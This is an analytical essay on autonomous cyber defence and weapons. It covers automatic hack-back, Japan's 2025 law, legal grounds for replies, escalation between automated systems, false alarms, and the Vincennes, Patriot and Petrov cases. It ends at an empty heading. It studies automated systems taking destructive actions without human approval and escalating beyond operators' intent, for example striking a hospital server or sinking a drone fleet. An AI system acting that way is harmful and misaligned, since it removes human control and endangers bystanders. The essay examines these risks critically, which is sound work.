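Suppose an attacker takes over a server at a hospital in a neutral country and uses it to send commands to the control computers of another country's power grid, and a district loses electricity. The grid's defence software is allowed to hack back automatically.

The software blocks the server's address within a second. The attacker switches to the server's second internet connection and the commands resume. Under the software's rules, this counts as proof that blocking has failed. A lookup of the new address returns only a country and the name of an internet provider, which is not enough to tell a hospital's server from one that criminals have rented.

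The software then enters the server, perhaps through the same flaw the attacker used. If it deletes only the attacker's program, it may do no harm, and the hospital may never notice. If it shuts the server down, the hospital loses access to its appointments and any laboratory results or drug records on the same machine, and the whole sequence could take less than a minute.

The attacker has lost only a hijacked computer and can move to another. The hospital's logs show a destructive intrusion from the country with the power cut, so the hospital's government may well mistake the defender for the aggressor. An attacker could choose the hospital to cause this mistake.

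The software correctly traced the commands to that server. Such technical attribution identifies a machine, for example by its internet address. Legal attribution to a state requires evidence that a state body, such as an intelligence service, ran the operation, or that a group carried it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Much of that evidence may lie outside the network, in informants' reports or intercepted calls, and attackers can plant false clues in their code. South Korea took several weeks to attribute even the sinking of a warship to North Korea.

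Recorded Future notes that 99.4 per cent of the attack packets observed in Japan had foreign source addresses. These addresses show where the last computer in each chain appeared to be, but they are weak evidence of who controlled it.

A person could have telephoned the hospital or its provider and asked them to unplug the server. That might have taken an hour, a long time without electricity, but it would have given the hospital a chance to protect its patients. Deeks and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which software on servers in one state causes deadly explosions at another state's power stations. Here the host state at least has a chance to act, but it denies responsibility and refuses to shut the servers down. The victim state, they write, might then claim a right to fire a missile at the server farm without knowing who was behind the attack.

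### MonsterMind and the American plans

In a 2014 interview with the magazine Wired, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described an NSA program called MonsterMind, then in development. He said it would search internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack, block the attack and strike back with no person involved. Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through other countries, so the United States might hit a Russian hospital in reply to an attack from China. He also said the program would need access to virtually all private communications entering the country from abroad.

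The NSA declined to comment on MonsterMind. Snowden's account remains the main public source for the claim that the program would retaliate automatically, and it is not known whether the agency ever built or used this feature. The detection and blocking he described are ordinary functions of network defence.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, showed interest in the idea in a 2016 study. In the passages that Deeks and colleagues quote, the board discussed "automated cyber responses" and asked readers to imagine an autonomous system controlling a "rapid-fire exchange of cyber weapons and defenses", finding and exploiting unknown flaws as it went. The board was proposing a future system, and the study does not show that one existed.

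American policy has at times favoured restraint. A 2012 presidential directive required officials to consider whether law enforcement or passive defence would be enough before turning to active cyber defence. The Trump administration replaced it with a classified directive in 2018. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons exempt cyber operations. According to the Australian paper, states generally have no specific public policy on autonomous cyber tools.

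In 2019, NATO researchers described a narrower design, a software agent that would run on a military platform such as a drone and destroy hostile software there when the drone had lost contact with its operators. The agent could act without permission and without ever leaving its own side's equipment.

### Japan's active cyber defence law

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed two laws that give the authorities an explicit power to hack back. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026) reports that the programme began on 1 October 2026. When police or the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, detect signs of a serious cyber attack, they may enter the servers involved and delete harmful programs. According to the Nippon.com article *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense*, they may also neutralise relay servers, such as the hospital's machine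 in the example above, and overload an attacker's server with requests.

An official quoted in TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026) compared the power to an "enemy base strike capability" in cyberspace. The comparison overstates the power's scope, since the law targets systems that attackers are using and applies only in restricted circumstances.

Japan's law requires human decisions between detecting an attack and responding to it. According to Security Affairs' *Japan passed a law allowing preemptive offensive cyber actions*, an independent commission set up in April 2026 must approve actions against hostile servers in advance. If there is no time to get approval, the amended police law lets officers act first and notify the commission afterwards. Officers must consult the foreign minister before entering a server abroad. The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to act against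 especially sophisticated and organised foreign attacks.

These steps make it hard to reply within seconds, and the published accounts of the law describe no automatic trigger. Automation is most likely to enter through the urgent exception, which removes the wait for the commission. It is not yet clear how strictly the commission will review urgent cases. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* questions the commission's effectiveness and independence.

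Japan's government also gained the power to act before it had the full means to detect attacks. Its new authority to collect and analyse communications data does not take effect until November 2027, according to Recorded Future. Until then, officials have less information for distinguishing an attacker's own server from someone else's server that the attacker is using. They are also under pressure to use the new powers. Associated Press' *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026) reports that intruders had broken into the systems of dozens of companies and government agencies by early November.

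### Can an automatic reply be lawful?

International law offers a state four main grounds for responding to a hostile cyber operation. They lead to different results for the hospital's server.

| Legal ground | What the state must show | Result for the hospital's server |
|---|---|---|
| Retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act | That its response breaks no rule | Covers blocking or slowing the traffic, but not damage to the server |
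| Countermeasure | That the target state broke international law; the reply must be proportionate, temporary and without force | Fails unless the hospital's country was itself in breach |
| Necessity | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, no other way to protect it, and no serious harm to another state's essential interests | Possible without knowing the attacker, but probably fails if the reply cripples the hospital |
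| Self-defence | An armed attack, and a reply that is necessary, proportionate and timely | Requires very grave effects from the power cut; states dispute whether it allows force in a country not responsible for the attack |

Stroppa concludes that autonomous tools cannot yet meet the conditions for any of these grounds except retorsion, because they lack the situational awareness and human judgement that the others require. As an example of automatic retorsion, she describes a tool that gains access to the attacker's network but does not use that access until the state decides what to do. Under the French and Iranian view of sovereignty, even gaining access would be unlawful.

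Schmitt finds nothing in the law that bars autonomous countermeasures in principle. In his view, autonomy makes the consequences of an operation harder to foresee but barely changes the rules, and the resulting problems are "dilemmas of fact, not law". A state that uses an autonomous tool accepts the risk, and if the tool hits the wrong country or does excessive harm, the state has broken the law.

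Before taking countermeasures, a state must normally call on the other state to stop, announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, which could rule out automatic countermeasures altogether. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted these rules, allows urgent countermeasures without the announcement. Several governments, including the French and the British, reject a duty to warn if a warning would defeat the measure or reveal a secret capability. Schmitt concludes that an automatic reply without notice can be lawful if the state can argue cogently that it had to act that way. Stroppa replies that the state must still call for an end to the breach first, and that somebody must judge the urgency in each case.

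Much of this dispute is about whether people can make the required judgements in advance. A government might decide today that an attempt to open a particular dam's floodgates would be a grave peril, and approve one limited reply to it. This seems a reasonable use of human judgement, even if the reply later runs automatically. France, however, says a government can invoke necessity only through a political decision in each case.

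Attribution is much harder to settle in advance, because nobody can know which state will be behind a future attack. An automatic countermeasure is therefore hard to defend even on Schmitt's more permissive view. A plea of necessity does not require attribution, but it covers only a reply that spares the essential interests of other countries, and a program that has only an internet address cannot check whether its reply will do so.

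Deeks and colleagues would limit an automatic response to the minimum needed to halt the attack until a person can evaluate the situation. The system would also raise an alarm, and political and military leaders would have to decide on any wider response. For the power grid, the system would refuse the server's traffic, disconnect the control computers from the internet if the commands continued, and wake someone who could telephone the hospital.

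## How two automated systems escalate against each other

An automatic reply such as the hack-back on the hospital's server requires only one state with an automated defence. If the opponent has one too, its software may treat the reply as a new attack and respond to it. Engineers on either side cannot predict this exchange by studying only their own system, because it also depends on the rules in the opponent's software.

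### Two fleets of underwater drones

Deeks illustrates the problem with an imaginary encounter at sea. States A and B have independently built armed underwater drones. Each tested its drones in conditions it thought realistic, but neither expected them to meet another uncrewed vessel.

A's drones detect B's drones just outside A's territorial sea. A's drones approach slowly and use active sonar, which sends out sound and analyses the echo, to find out what weapons B's drones carry. B's drones jam the sonar with noise, as B trained them to do against any opponent's active sonar. A trained its drones to treat jamming as hostile, so they fire warning shots near its source. B built its drones to defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they fire missiles at all of A's drones and sink them.

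No part of either system failed, and each rule had a plausible purpose. A coastal state has good reason to identify armed vessels near its waters, and jamming hides a vessel without damaging anything. American naval guidance does not count a warning shot as a use of force, and navies commonly let a crew return fire. The escalation from a sonar pulse to a lost fleet required both sets of rules, because A's rules included no action that would sink a vessel, and B's drones would have sunk nothing if A's drones had not fired.

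Deeks questions A's choice of jamming as a trigger and leans towards finding both states at fault. A human captain would probably have understood the warning shot as a demand to leave, but B's drones had no rule for warnings, so their rule for incoming fire applied.

This is inadvertent escalation, which results from deliberate acts whose effect on the opponent nobody foresaw. Here those acts were the programmers' choices, made perhaps years before the encounter. Accidental escalation starts with a malfunction or an unauthorised act. An armed force can reduce it with more reliable equipment, but more reliable drones would have made no difference in Deeks's case.

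Testing would help only if it covered the right pair of designs. If six navies each operate one design, there are fifteen pairs of designs from different navies. If each navy adds a second version, there are sixty. Unless two navies cooperate, each can test its real software only against its own guess at the other's rules.

### When force grows and when it fades

A simple model shows when such an exchange gets out of hand. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from a study. Suppose A answers any use of force with *a* times the force it received, and B answers with *b* times. One full exchange then multiplies the force by *ab*, which is called the loop gain. After *n* full exchanges, an opening act of size *F* has become

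*F* × (*ab*)ⁿ.

The force grows if *ab* is greater than 1 and fades if it is less.

If both factors are 1.2 and there is one reply every two seconds, the tenth reply has about 6 times the force of the opening act, and the thirtieth, one minute into the exchange, has about 237 times. If both factors are 0.8, the tenth reply has about a tenth of the opening force and the thirtieth about a thousandth, so the exchange dies out.

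Two systems programmed for strict proportionality, each meant to return exactly the harm it suffered, will still reach a factor of 1.2 if each overestimates that harm by 20 per cent. A damage-assessment program that counts every doubtful building as destroyed could easily make an error that large.

Linking systems can further raise the factor by which each reply exceeds the attack before it. If one radar reports an attack to two batteries and each sends a proportionate reply, the defender responds with twice the force it received. If both states make this mistake, the tenth reply is 1,024 times as large as the first attack. A well-designed network avoids this duplication by assigning each target to one weapon, so linking can also lower the loop gain.

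Restraint on one side may not be enough to prevent escalation. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Eisen describes how two online booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other in 2011. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other then set its price at 1.270589 times the first program's price. Eisen suspects that the second seller did not own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if a customer ordered it. The loop gain was 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.27, so both prices rose by about 27 per cent a day even though one program always undercut the other.

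The more expensive copy peaked at almost $23.7 million on 18 April. The next day the cheaper one dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. Starting from that price, the two programs would have needed about 51 days to reach the peak again. Either seller could have checked the page and stopped the spiral on any of those days.

The factor can change as force increases. In *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016) asked pairs of people to press on each other's fingers through robotic levers and to return exactly the force they felt. The robot started each trial with a push of 2 to 10 newtons, and the pair then exchanged it six times. People returned small forces too strongly and large ones too weakly, so pairs separated by a curtain settled near the force where the two errors cancelled, about 2 newtons. An earlier experiment by Shergill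 and colleagues had suggested that such exchanges would escalate indefinitely, but it had not tested the larger forces.

When Takagi and his colleagues seated other pairs face to face, 22 of the 30 people pressed back much more weakly, and the force decayed rapidly. An experiment with fingers on levers is poor evidence about missiles, but the same mathematics applies to both. If the factor by which each side multiplies the force it receives falls below 1 as force increases, the exchange levels off by itself.

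### Thresholds, ceilings and delays

Real systems ignore small events. If both sides disregard anything below 5 units of force, a stray shot of 1 unit triggers no response, even with a high loop gain, but a shot of 6 units starts the same growth as before. A threshold therefore makes a runaway exchange less likely to begin, but does not slow one that has begun.

Limited ammunition also ends the exchange, but only after both sides have fired nearly everything. If each side has ammunition equal to 100 times the opening shot and both factors are 1.2, both run out after about forty seconds.

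The delay between replies determines how far an exchange grows before somebody can intervene, but not whether it grows. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to understand what is happening and switch off the automatic replies. If replies come every two seconds, there will be sixty in that time, and the force would grow to more than 50,000 times that of the opening act if the ammunition lasted. If they come once a minute, there will be only two, and the force will grow to 1.44 times that of the opening act.

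Two minutes may be optimistic. *Autonomous weapons operational risk*, a 2016 study by Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators took eight minutes to discover that an emergency cooling valve had been left closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. They had about 2,000 alarms in the control room and could not tell which instruments were faulty.

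Scharre borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are "normal", meaning they will happen sooner or later, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Scharre adds that in war, an opponent speeds up events, hides information and brings its own system, and nobody has tested how the two systems interact.

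The model leaves out the possibility that a strike could destroy the opponent's launchers, which would reduce the opponent's factor to zero and end the exchange in a one-sided defeat. It also leaves out third states, which may join. Most importantly, it treats force as a single quantity, while Deeks's drones moved between different kinds of act, from noise to a warning shot to missiles, and there is no sensible way to say how many warning shots equal a missile. The model therefore suits artillery duels and floods of internet traffic better than encounters that escalate from one kind of act to another.

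### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems driving one another to a result nobody wanted occurred in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Worries about Greece had pushed prices down since the morning. The Dow Jones index was down about 1.5 per cent by 2 p.m., according to the SEC, the American securities regulator, and it kept falling.

At around 2.30, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth more than $4 billion. E-minis are futures tied to the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program offered contracts at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

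High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts but soon began selling too. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the official timeline. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the futures price fell by about 3 per cent. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders passed around more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Futures trading then paused automatically for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

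The selling program had its own feedback loop, because it sold 9 per cent of the trading volume and its sales added to that volume. If each contract it sold changed hands more than about eleven times in the next minute, the program would sell faster in the minute after that. The high-frequency traders pushed that number up by passing contracts back and forth, and the program counted this trading as volume without checking what it meant.

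*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report by staff of the US securities and futures regulators (the SEC and CFTC), found that the main share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. Some accounts say the indices fell 9 per cent in five minutes, which apparently includes the earlier losses. As prices collapsed, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60 per cent away from those of moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

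Traders and researchers still dispute the cause. The official report emphasised the large sell order. The exchange that ran the futures market replied that the order was legitimate hedging and made up 1.3 per cent of the day's volume. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", because buyers had already become scarce when the order arrived. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel. American prosecutors said these orders had contributed to the crash.

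Academic explanations also differ. According to the survey in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that, before the crash, ordinary buyers faced a growing risk of trading with people who knew more than they did. Cespa and Foucault blame a spiral in which scarce trading makes prices less informative, which makes trading scarcer.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined every E-mini transaction on that day and the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This is the most useful finding for military purposes. The traders' programs followed their usual rules in unusual conditions, as Deeks's drones did.

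### From flash crash to flash war

Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) of a "flash war", a conflict that interacting automated systems start or widen before people can intervene. He repeated the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that competition forces each side to go faster until machines escalate in ways that people struggle to control.

The comparison between trading firms and armed forces is sound in three respects. Both keep their software secret from competitors, both gain from speed, and neither can test its system against the real opponent before using it.

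The comparison with the market crash is weaker when it comes to why prices fell so far. According to *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021), the official inquiry found that most participants' systems had stopped trading automatically when the sudden price change broke their risk limits. Fewer buyers remained, so the price fell further. In a battle, a weapon that automatically stopped firing would calm the fight, unless the opponent used the pause to advance.

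Military escalation is also harder to stop or reverse than runaway trading. The exchanges could cancel the worst trades, but no one can undo a missile strike on a ship. An exchange can also halt all trading at once, but no authority has that power over two opposing armies.

Rare combinations also have far more chances to occur in markets. One data set cited in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* contains 18,520 small crashes. Trading programs interact all day, so engineers see their failures and can correct them. Automated weapons of hostile states seldom interact outside war, so there should be fewer military incidents, but the first serious one may involve systems that have never interacted before.

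In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton write that human investors made the crash worse by selling, and that a hurried commander could make a military crisis worse too. If an AI system warned that Russian tanks had crossed into NATO territory and proposed several responses, the commander might have minutes to choose and no means of checking the warning. A system built to maximise the chance of winning might recommend escalation as the best move in the battle, even if it led to a wider war. This danger exists even with a person in the loop, but the escalation is slower than in a flash war, and the commander can ignore the advice.

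### Why a crisis is the most dangerous moment

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) argues that automated weapons would increase crisis instability. A crisis is unstable when each side has reason to strike first because it may lose its weapons if it waits. In the paper's scenario, two states expect war, and each has sent a swarm of drones close to the other's. Each swarm's control software has a split second to react to signs of an attack. It can evade or strike, and if it does neither, the swarm may be destroyed. Sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could start the fighting.

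This fear would lower the 91 per cent threshold for a strike across the border. Suppose a mistaken strike still does 500 units of harm, but waiting could now cost the state its whole swarm and leave it defenceless, a harm of 5,000 units instead of 50. The threshold falls to 500 / (500 + 5,000), or about 9 per cent. Software that minimises expected harm will now strike on a weak suspicion that it would not have acted on before. The opponent's software will do the same because it faces the same danger.

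Altmann and Sauer write that during the Cold War, people had time to find out that an alarm was false. Bombers and cruise missiles took hours to arrive, and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes. Washington and Moscow could also use a hotline. States that automate their responses to gain speed give up this time to check for false alarms.

Altmann and Sauer hold that nobody can test such encounters or foresee all their outcomes. A state cannot foresee every outcome, but it can simulate many possible opponents and discard rules that escalate against most of them. Altmann and Sauer also say that the mechanism requires two sides with comparable weapons. If only one side has automated swarms, no second system reacts to the first, although the stronger side may be more willing to attack when it risks no soldiers.

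Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine political leaders who show toughness during negotiations by coding stricter red lines into fleets of border drones. The automatic counter-attacks are excessive, each one crosses another of the opponent's red lines, and a leader who tries to reverse the process looks weak. The story ends with almost everyone dead, which would take many further steps that leaders could refuse. The early part is more believable, because politicians do make threats that they later find hard to withdraw.

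### What slows or stops an exchange

Most weapons take time to reach their targets, which is a serious objection to the idea of a flash war. The times below assume that drones fly at 50 metres a second and cruise missiles at 250.

| Weapons | Time for an attack to take effect | What else limits the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations and jamming | Often under a second | Very little, though a defender can repair the flaw an attack used |
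| Drones 500 metres apart | 10 seconds | The number of drones and their batteries |
| Rockets fired from 15 kilometres | About 40 seconds | Ammunition and reloading |
| Cruise missiles fired from 500 kilometres | About 33 minutes | Small and expensive stocks |
| Nuclear ballistic missiles | 10 to 30 minutes | Leaders' control over launch |

A flash war is therefore most plausible over computer networks and between drones at close range. Cruise missiles leave time for a telephone call between the first impact and the next.

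However, a missile's flight time protects people only if someone uses it to decide how to respond. Satellites and radars can detect many missiles long before they land, and an automated defence could respond to the launch without waiting for the impact. If each side launched one minute after it detected the other's launch, the two sides would launch thirty replies before the first missile, with a thirty-minute flight, reached its target. A state has little reason to build such a system unless it fears that a first attack would destroy its weapons.

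Even slow systems can escalate before humans intervene if nobody is in contact with the weapons. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged drone may have no quick way to get instructions. The exchange between Deeks's two fleets could have lasted an hour, and their governments might still have learned of it only afterwards.

Ammunition is a firmer limit for guns and missiles. A gun like Phalanx soon needs reloading, and most armed forces have few long-range missiles. The limit is much weaker for cheap drones, and software can repeat a cyber attack at almost no cost. Running out of ammunition ends only the automatic phase, and leaders who have just lost a base may order the next attack themselves.

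For uncrewed weapons, the strongest reply to the flash war argument is that engineers can program them for restraint. A machine feels no fear or anger, and it can hold fire even if it will be destroyed. A state that sets its response factor at 0.5, answering with half the force it receives, keeps the loop gain below 1 as long as the opponent answers with less than twice the force it receives. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, similarly reports that some experts consider automated systems non-escalatory because they put fewer soldiers at risk. But an opponent who discovers the restraint can exploit it by attacking in small steps. States will probably accept restraint more readily for a patrol drone than for the defence of a crewed ship, where holding fire could lead to two hundred deaths.

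Leaders also have a strong interest in keeping control. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that armed forces will act against this interest. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they test them. Faster detection could even give leaders more time to think. In his view, the danger depends largely on how confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Confident states have little to gain from risky automation, while North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted. Horowitz concedes that there is too little evidence to settle the question. His argument is most convincing for nuclear weapons, over which leaders keep unusually tight control. It is less convincing for jammers and small drones, because ministers may never see the rules for using them.

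States have contained many dangerous incidents. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. By his own account, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, because killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In the model's terms, he reduced his side's factor to almost zero. An automated defence might have applied the same rule, but only if someone had written it in advance.

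*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines the Cold War conflicts in which the superpowers backed opposite sides. None led to a direct war between the superpowers, which the paper attributes to communication between them, hours in which to decide, the distance each could keep from the allies who did the fighting, and red lines that both understood. These were sometimes barely enough. The record is good evidence that governments can stop escalation when they have hours to act, but it gives little reason to expect that they could stop it in the first minute of an exchange between machines.

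In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) finds that the use of AI neither raises nor lowers the threshold for using nuclear weapons. The target, the damage and the casualties matter more. At a workshop for the study, experts ranked possible responses to a hypothetical mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to strikes, and considered a nuclear response unacceptable.

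These experts were people with time for discussion, so the finding applies to decisions that leaders still make themselves. A government that learned of Deeks's encounter afterward would have such a decision to make. It would have lost some machines but no sailors, and it could take days to choose a response, provided that no other automated system had already reacted to the missiles.

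## False alarms, deception and provocation

The encounter between the two underwater fleets began with a real sonar pulse, but linked systems can also start fighting because a sensor or program reports an attack that is not happening. A good sensor very rarely raises a false alarm. But a network has many sensors running every day, and real attacks are so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber them.

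### The arithmetic of false alarms

Imagine a border with 20 linked sensors. The numbers here are illustrative. On any given day, each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting an attack when there is none, which works out at one false alarm in about 27 years. Twenty sensors have 7,300 chances a year to make this mistake. If a report from any one of them can trigger a response, the chance of at least one false trigger within a year is

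1 − 0.9999⁷³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.52, or about 52 per cent.

Now suppose that two sensors must report an attack on the same day, and that their errors are independent, so a false alarm at one makes a false alarm at another no more likely. Twenty sensors form 190 pairs, and both sensors in any given pair give false alarms on one day in 100 million. The chance of a false trigger within a year falls to 365 × 190 / 100,000,000, or about 0.07 per cent.

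The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how often real attacks happen, known as the base rate. Suppose a real attack comes on 1 day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years, and the network detects 99 per cent of real attacks under either rule.

| In 100,000 days | Any one sensor can trigger | Two sensors must report |
|---|---|---|
| False triggers | About 200 | About 0.2 |
| Real attacks detected | About 1 | About 1 |
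| Share of alarms that are genuine | About 0.5 per cent | About 84 per cent |

In the example of the base near the orchard, firing the gun required a 2 per cent chance that a rocket was real, and a strike across the border required 91 per cent. An alarm from one sensor would therefore justify neither, and an alarm from two would justify only the gun. However, the two-sensor rule ignores a low-flying drone that passes only one sensor.

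A real attack is more likely in a crisis. If the chance of one on a given day is 1 in 100, an alarm from a single sensor is genuine about 83 per cent of the time. But a crisis also brings more aircraft, jamming and reports from nervous observers. If each sensor's false alarms become ten times as frequent, the figure drops to about 33 per cent. Deeks and colleagues suggest that states could use machine learning to weigh the harm from false positives against the harm from false negatives. They point out that health services do this routinely, and doubt that senior officials do anything as detailed before they use force.

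### Why sensors make the same mistake

The 84 per cent figure holds only if the sensors err independently, which linked sensors seldom do. They may run the same classification program, so that one faulty update affects them all, or different programs trained on the same recordings. A second report may be a copy of the first that has returned over the network under another label. The sensors may also all work correctly and detect the same decoy.

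Suppose such a shared cause produces a false alarm at several sensors on 1 day in 100,000, a tenth as often as any one sensor gives a false alarm. Under the two-sensor rule, the share of alarms that are genuine drops from 84 to about 45 per cent, and the yearly chance of a false trigger rises sixfold. Requiring reports from three or five sensors hardly helps, because the shared cause affects those as well. Sensors that work in different ways help more, because a drone that imitates a rocket's radar echo does not give off a rocket's heat. Perimeter's designers combined several kinds of sensor for a similar reason.

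A change of surroundings can also make several sensors unreliable at once. ARI reports that developers had trained Maven's image recognition mainly on pictures from the Middle East. It worked badly when the Americans applied it to Ukraine in 2022, until they added satellite images from there. Every sensor that used the model would have been affected, even though nothing had broken.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

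On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, over the Strait of Hormuz. All 290 people aboard died (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The Vincennes carried the Aegis system and was fighting Iranian gunboats when the flight took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The missiles hit the airliner seven minutes and eight seconds after radar first detected it.

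According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's data tapes show that the aircraft climbed steadily to about 13,000 feet and that the system received only a civilian identification code from it. But an operator had read a military code on a separate display. He had set that equipment to the distance of the airfield, and the setting did not change as the aircraft moved, so the code may have come from another plane. He identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter, and almost everyone in the control room accepted this.

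Less than a minute before the missile launch, an officer reported that the aircraft was descending. Three other crew members supported him. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the investigation that it was unclear whether they had reached this conclusion independently. Their four reports may therefore have amounted to only one piece of evidence, as can also happen with reports from linked sensors.

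Crowe wrote that the investigators could not satisfactorily reconcile these reports with the data. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy historian's account, offers the link between the ships as an explanation. The Vincennes had given the airliner the track number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had numbered it 4131. The linked system kept 4131 for the airliner and reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, his crew correctly answered that it was descending at 450 knots, but that number now belonged to the jet, not the airliner.

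The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, had worked out from the aircraft's steady climb and lack of military radar signals that it was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

Crowe thought Aegis had performed as designed, since it was not built to identify types of aircraft. He also thought the mistakes had probably not decided the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield was flying straight at the ship and not answering warnings, and the captain had to treat it as hostile. Cox reports that other naval officers blamed the captain's aggressiveness, which had led him into Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats. If Crowe was right, better data would not have saved the airliner, and a program with the same rules on when to fire would probably have fired too.

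### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged eleven targets. Two were friendly aircraft that the software had misidentified, and three airmen died.

The first was a British Tornado returning to an airbase in Kuwait. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to Energy Daily's summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder, which sends a coded reply to friendly radars, had failed. A simpler code that all coalition aircraft used would have identified it, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery. The software also applied generic criteria for anti-radiation missiles and had no data specific to Iraq. It in effect ignored how unlikely such a missile was, since they usually come from aircraft and Iraq had none in the air.

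ARI puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds. The Army then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a crew would have to take a deliberate step before firing. Soon afterwards, Patriot classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation. He either did not know or had forgotten that the system engaged automatically in that mode, so the step meant to prevent automatic firing triggered it, and the missiles killed the pilot.

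After a task force studied Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board found the operating procedure largely automatic. According to MIT Technology Review, it added that "the operators were trained to trust the system's software", a design that made sense for heavy missile attacks. SpaceNews reports that the board wanted crews to have a greater role in choosing targets. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the board was also puzzled that nobody had fixed friend-or-foe faults revealed in many exercises. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) blamed twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which crews had lost some of the skills needed to track other aircraft.

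### Automation bias

People tend to accept what a machine reports without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. Carlson went further and set aside his own correct judgement in favour of a machine on another ship. ARI cites research finding that the bias grows stronger when people have less time.

In the border example, an operator is in effect one more sensor. Suppose she reviews the alarms that pass the two-sensor rule and accepts every real one. If she judges for herself and rejects 19 out of 20 false alarms, the share of genuine alarms among those she approves rises from 84 to about 99 per cent, enough to justify the strike across the border. If she trusts the software and rejects only 1 false alarm in 10, the share rises to about 85 per cent, barely better than with no operator, although the network formally has a human in the loop in both cases.

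Her independence also depends on what evidence she can see. If she can see only the screen that raised the alarm, she will probably make the same mistake as the software, even with plenty of time.

### Petrov's false alarm, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

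In interviews after the Cold War, Petrov said he had expected a real attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars, a different kind of check, had not confirmed the launches, though a missile would have needed several more minutes to come within their range. Petrov did roughly the base-rate calculation in his head, and he also used knowledge the satellite system did not have about how a government would start a nuclear war.

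It is hard to know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often credit him with it. He had no authority to launch missiles. His report would have gone up a chain of officers and leaders, any of whom might have had the same doubts. He later said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false. But US-Soviet relations were very bad that month, since the Soviet Union had just shot down a Korean airliner, and a report of a confirmed attack would have left Soviet leaders only minutes to decide.

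### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

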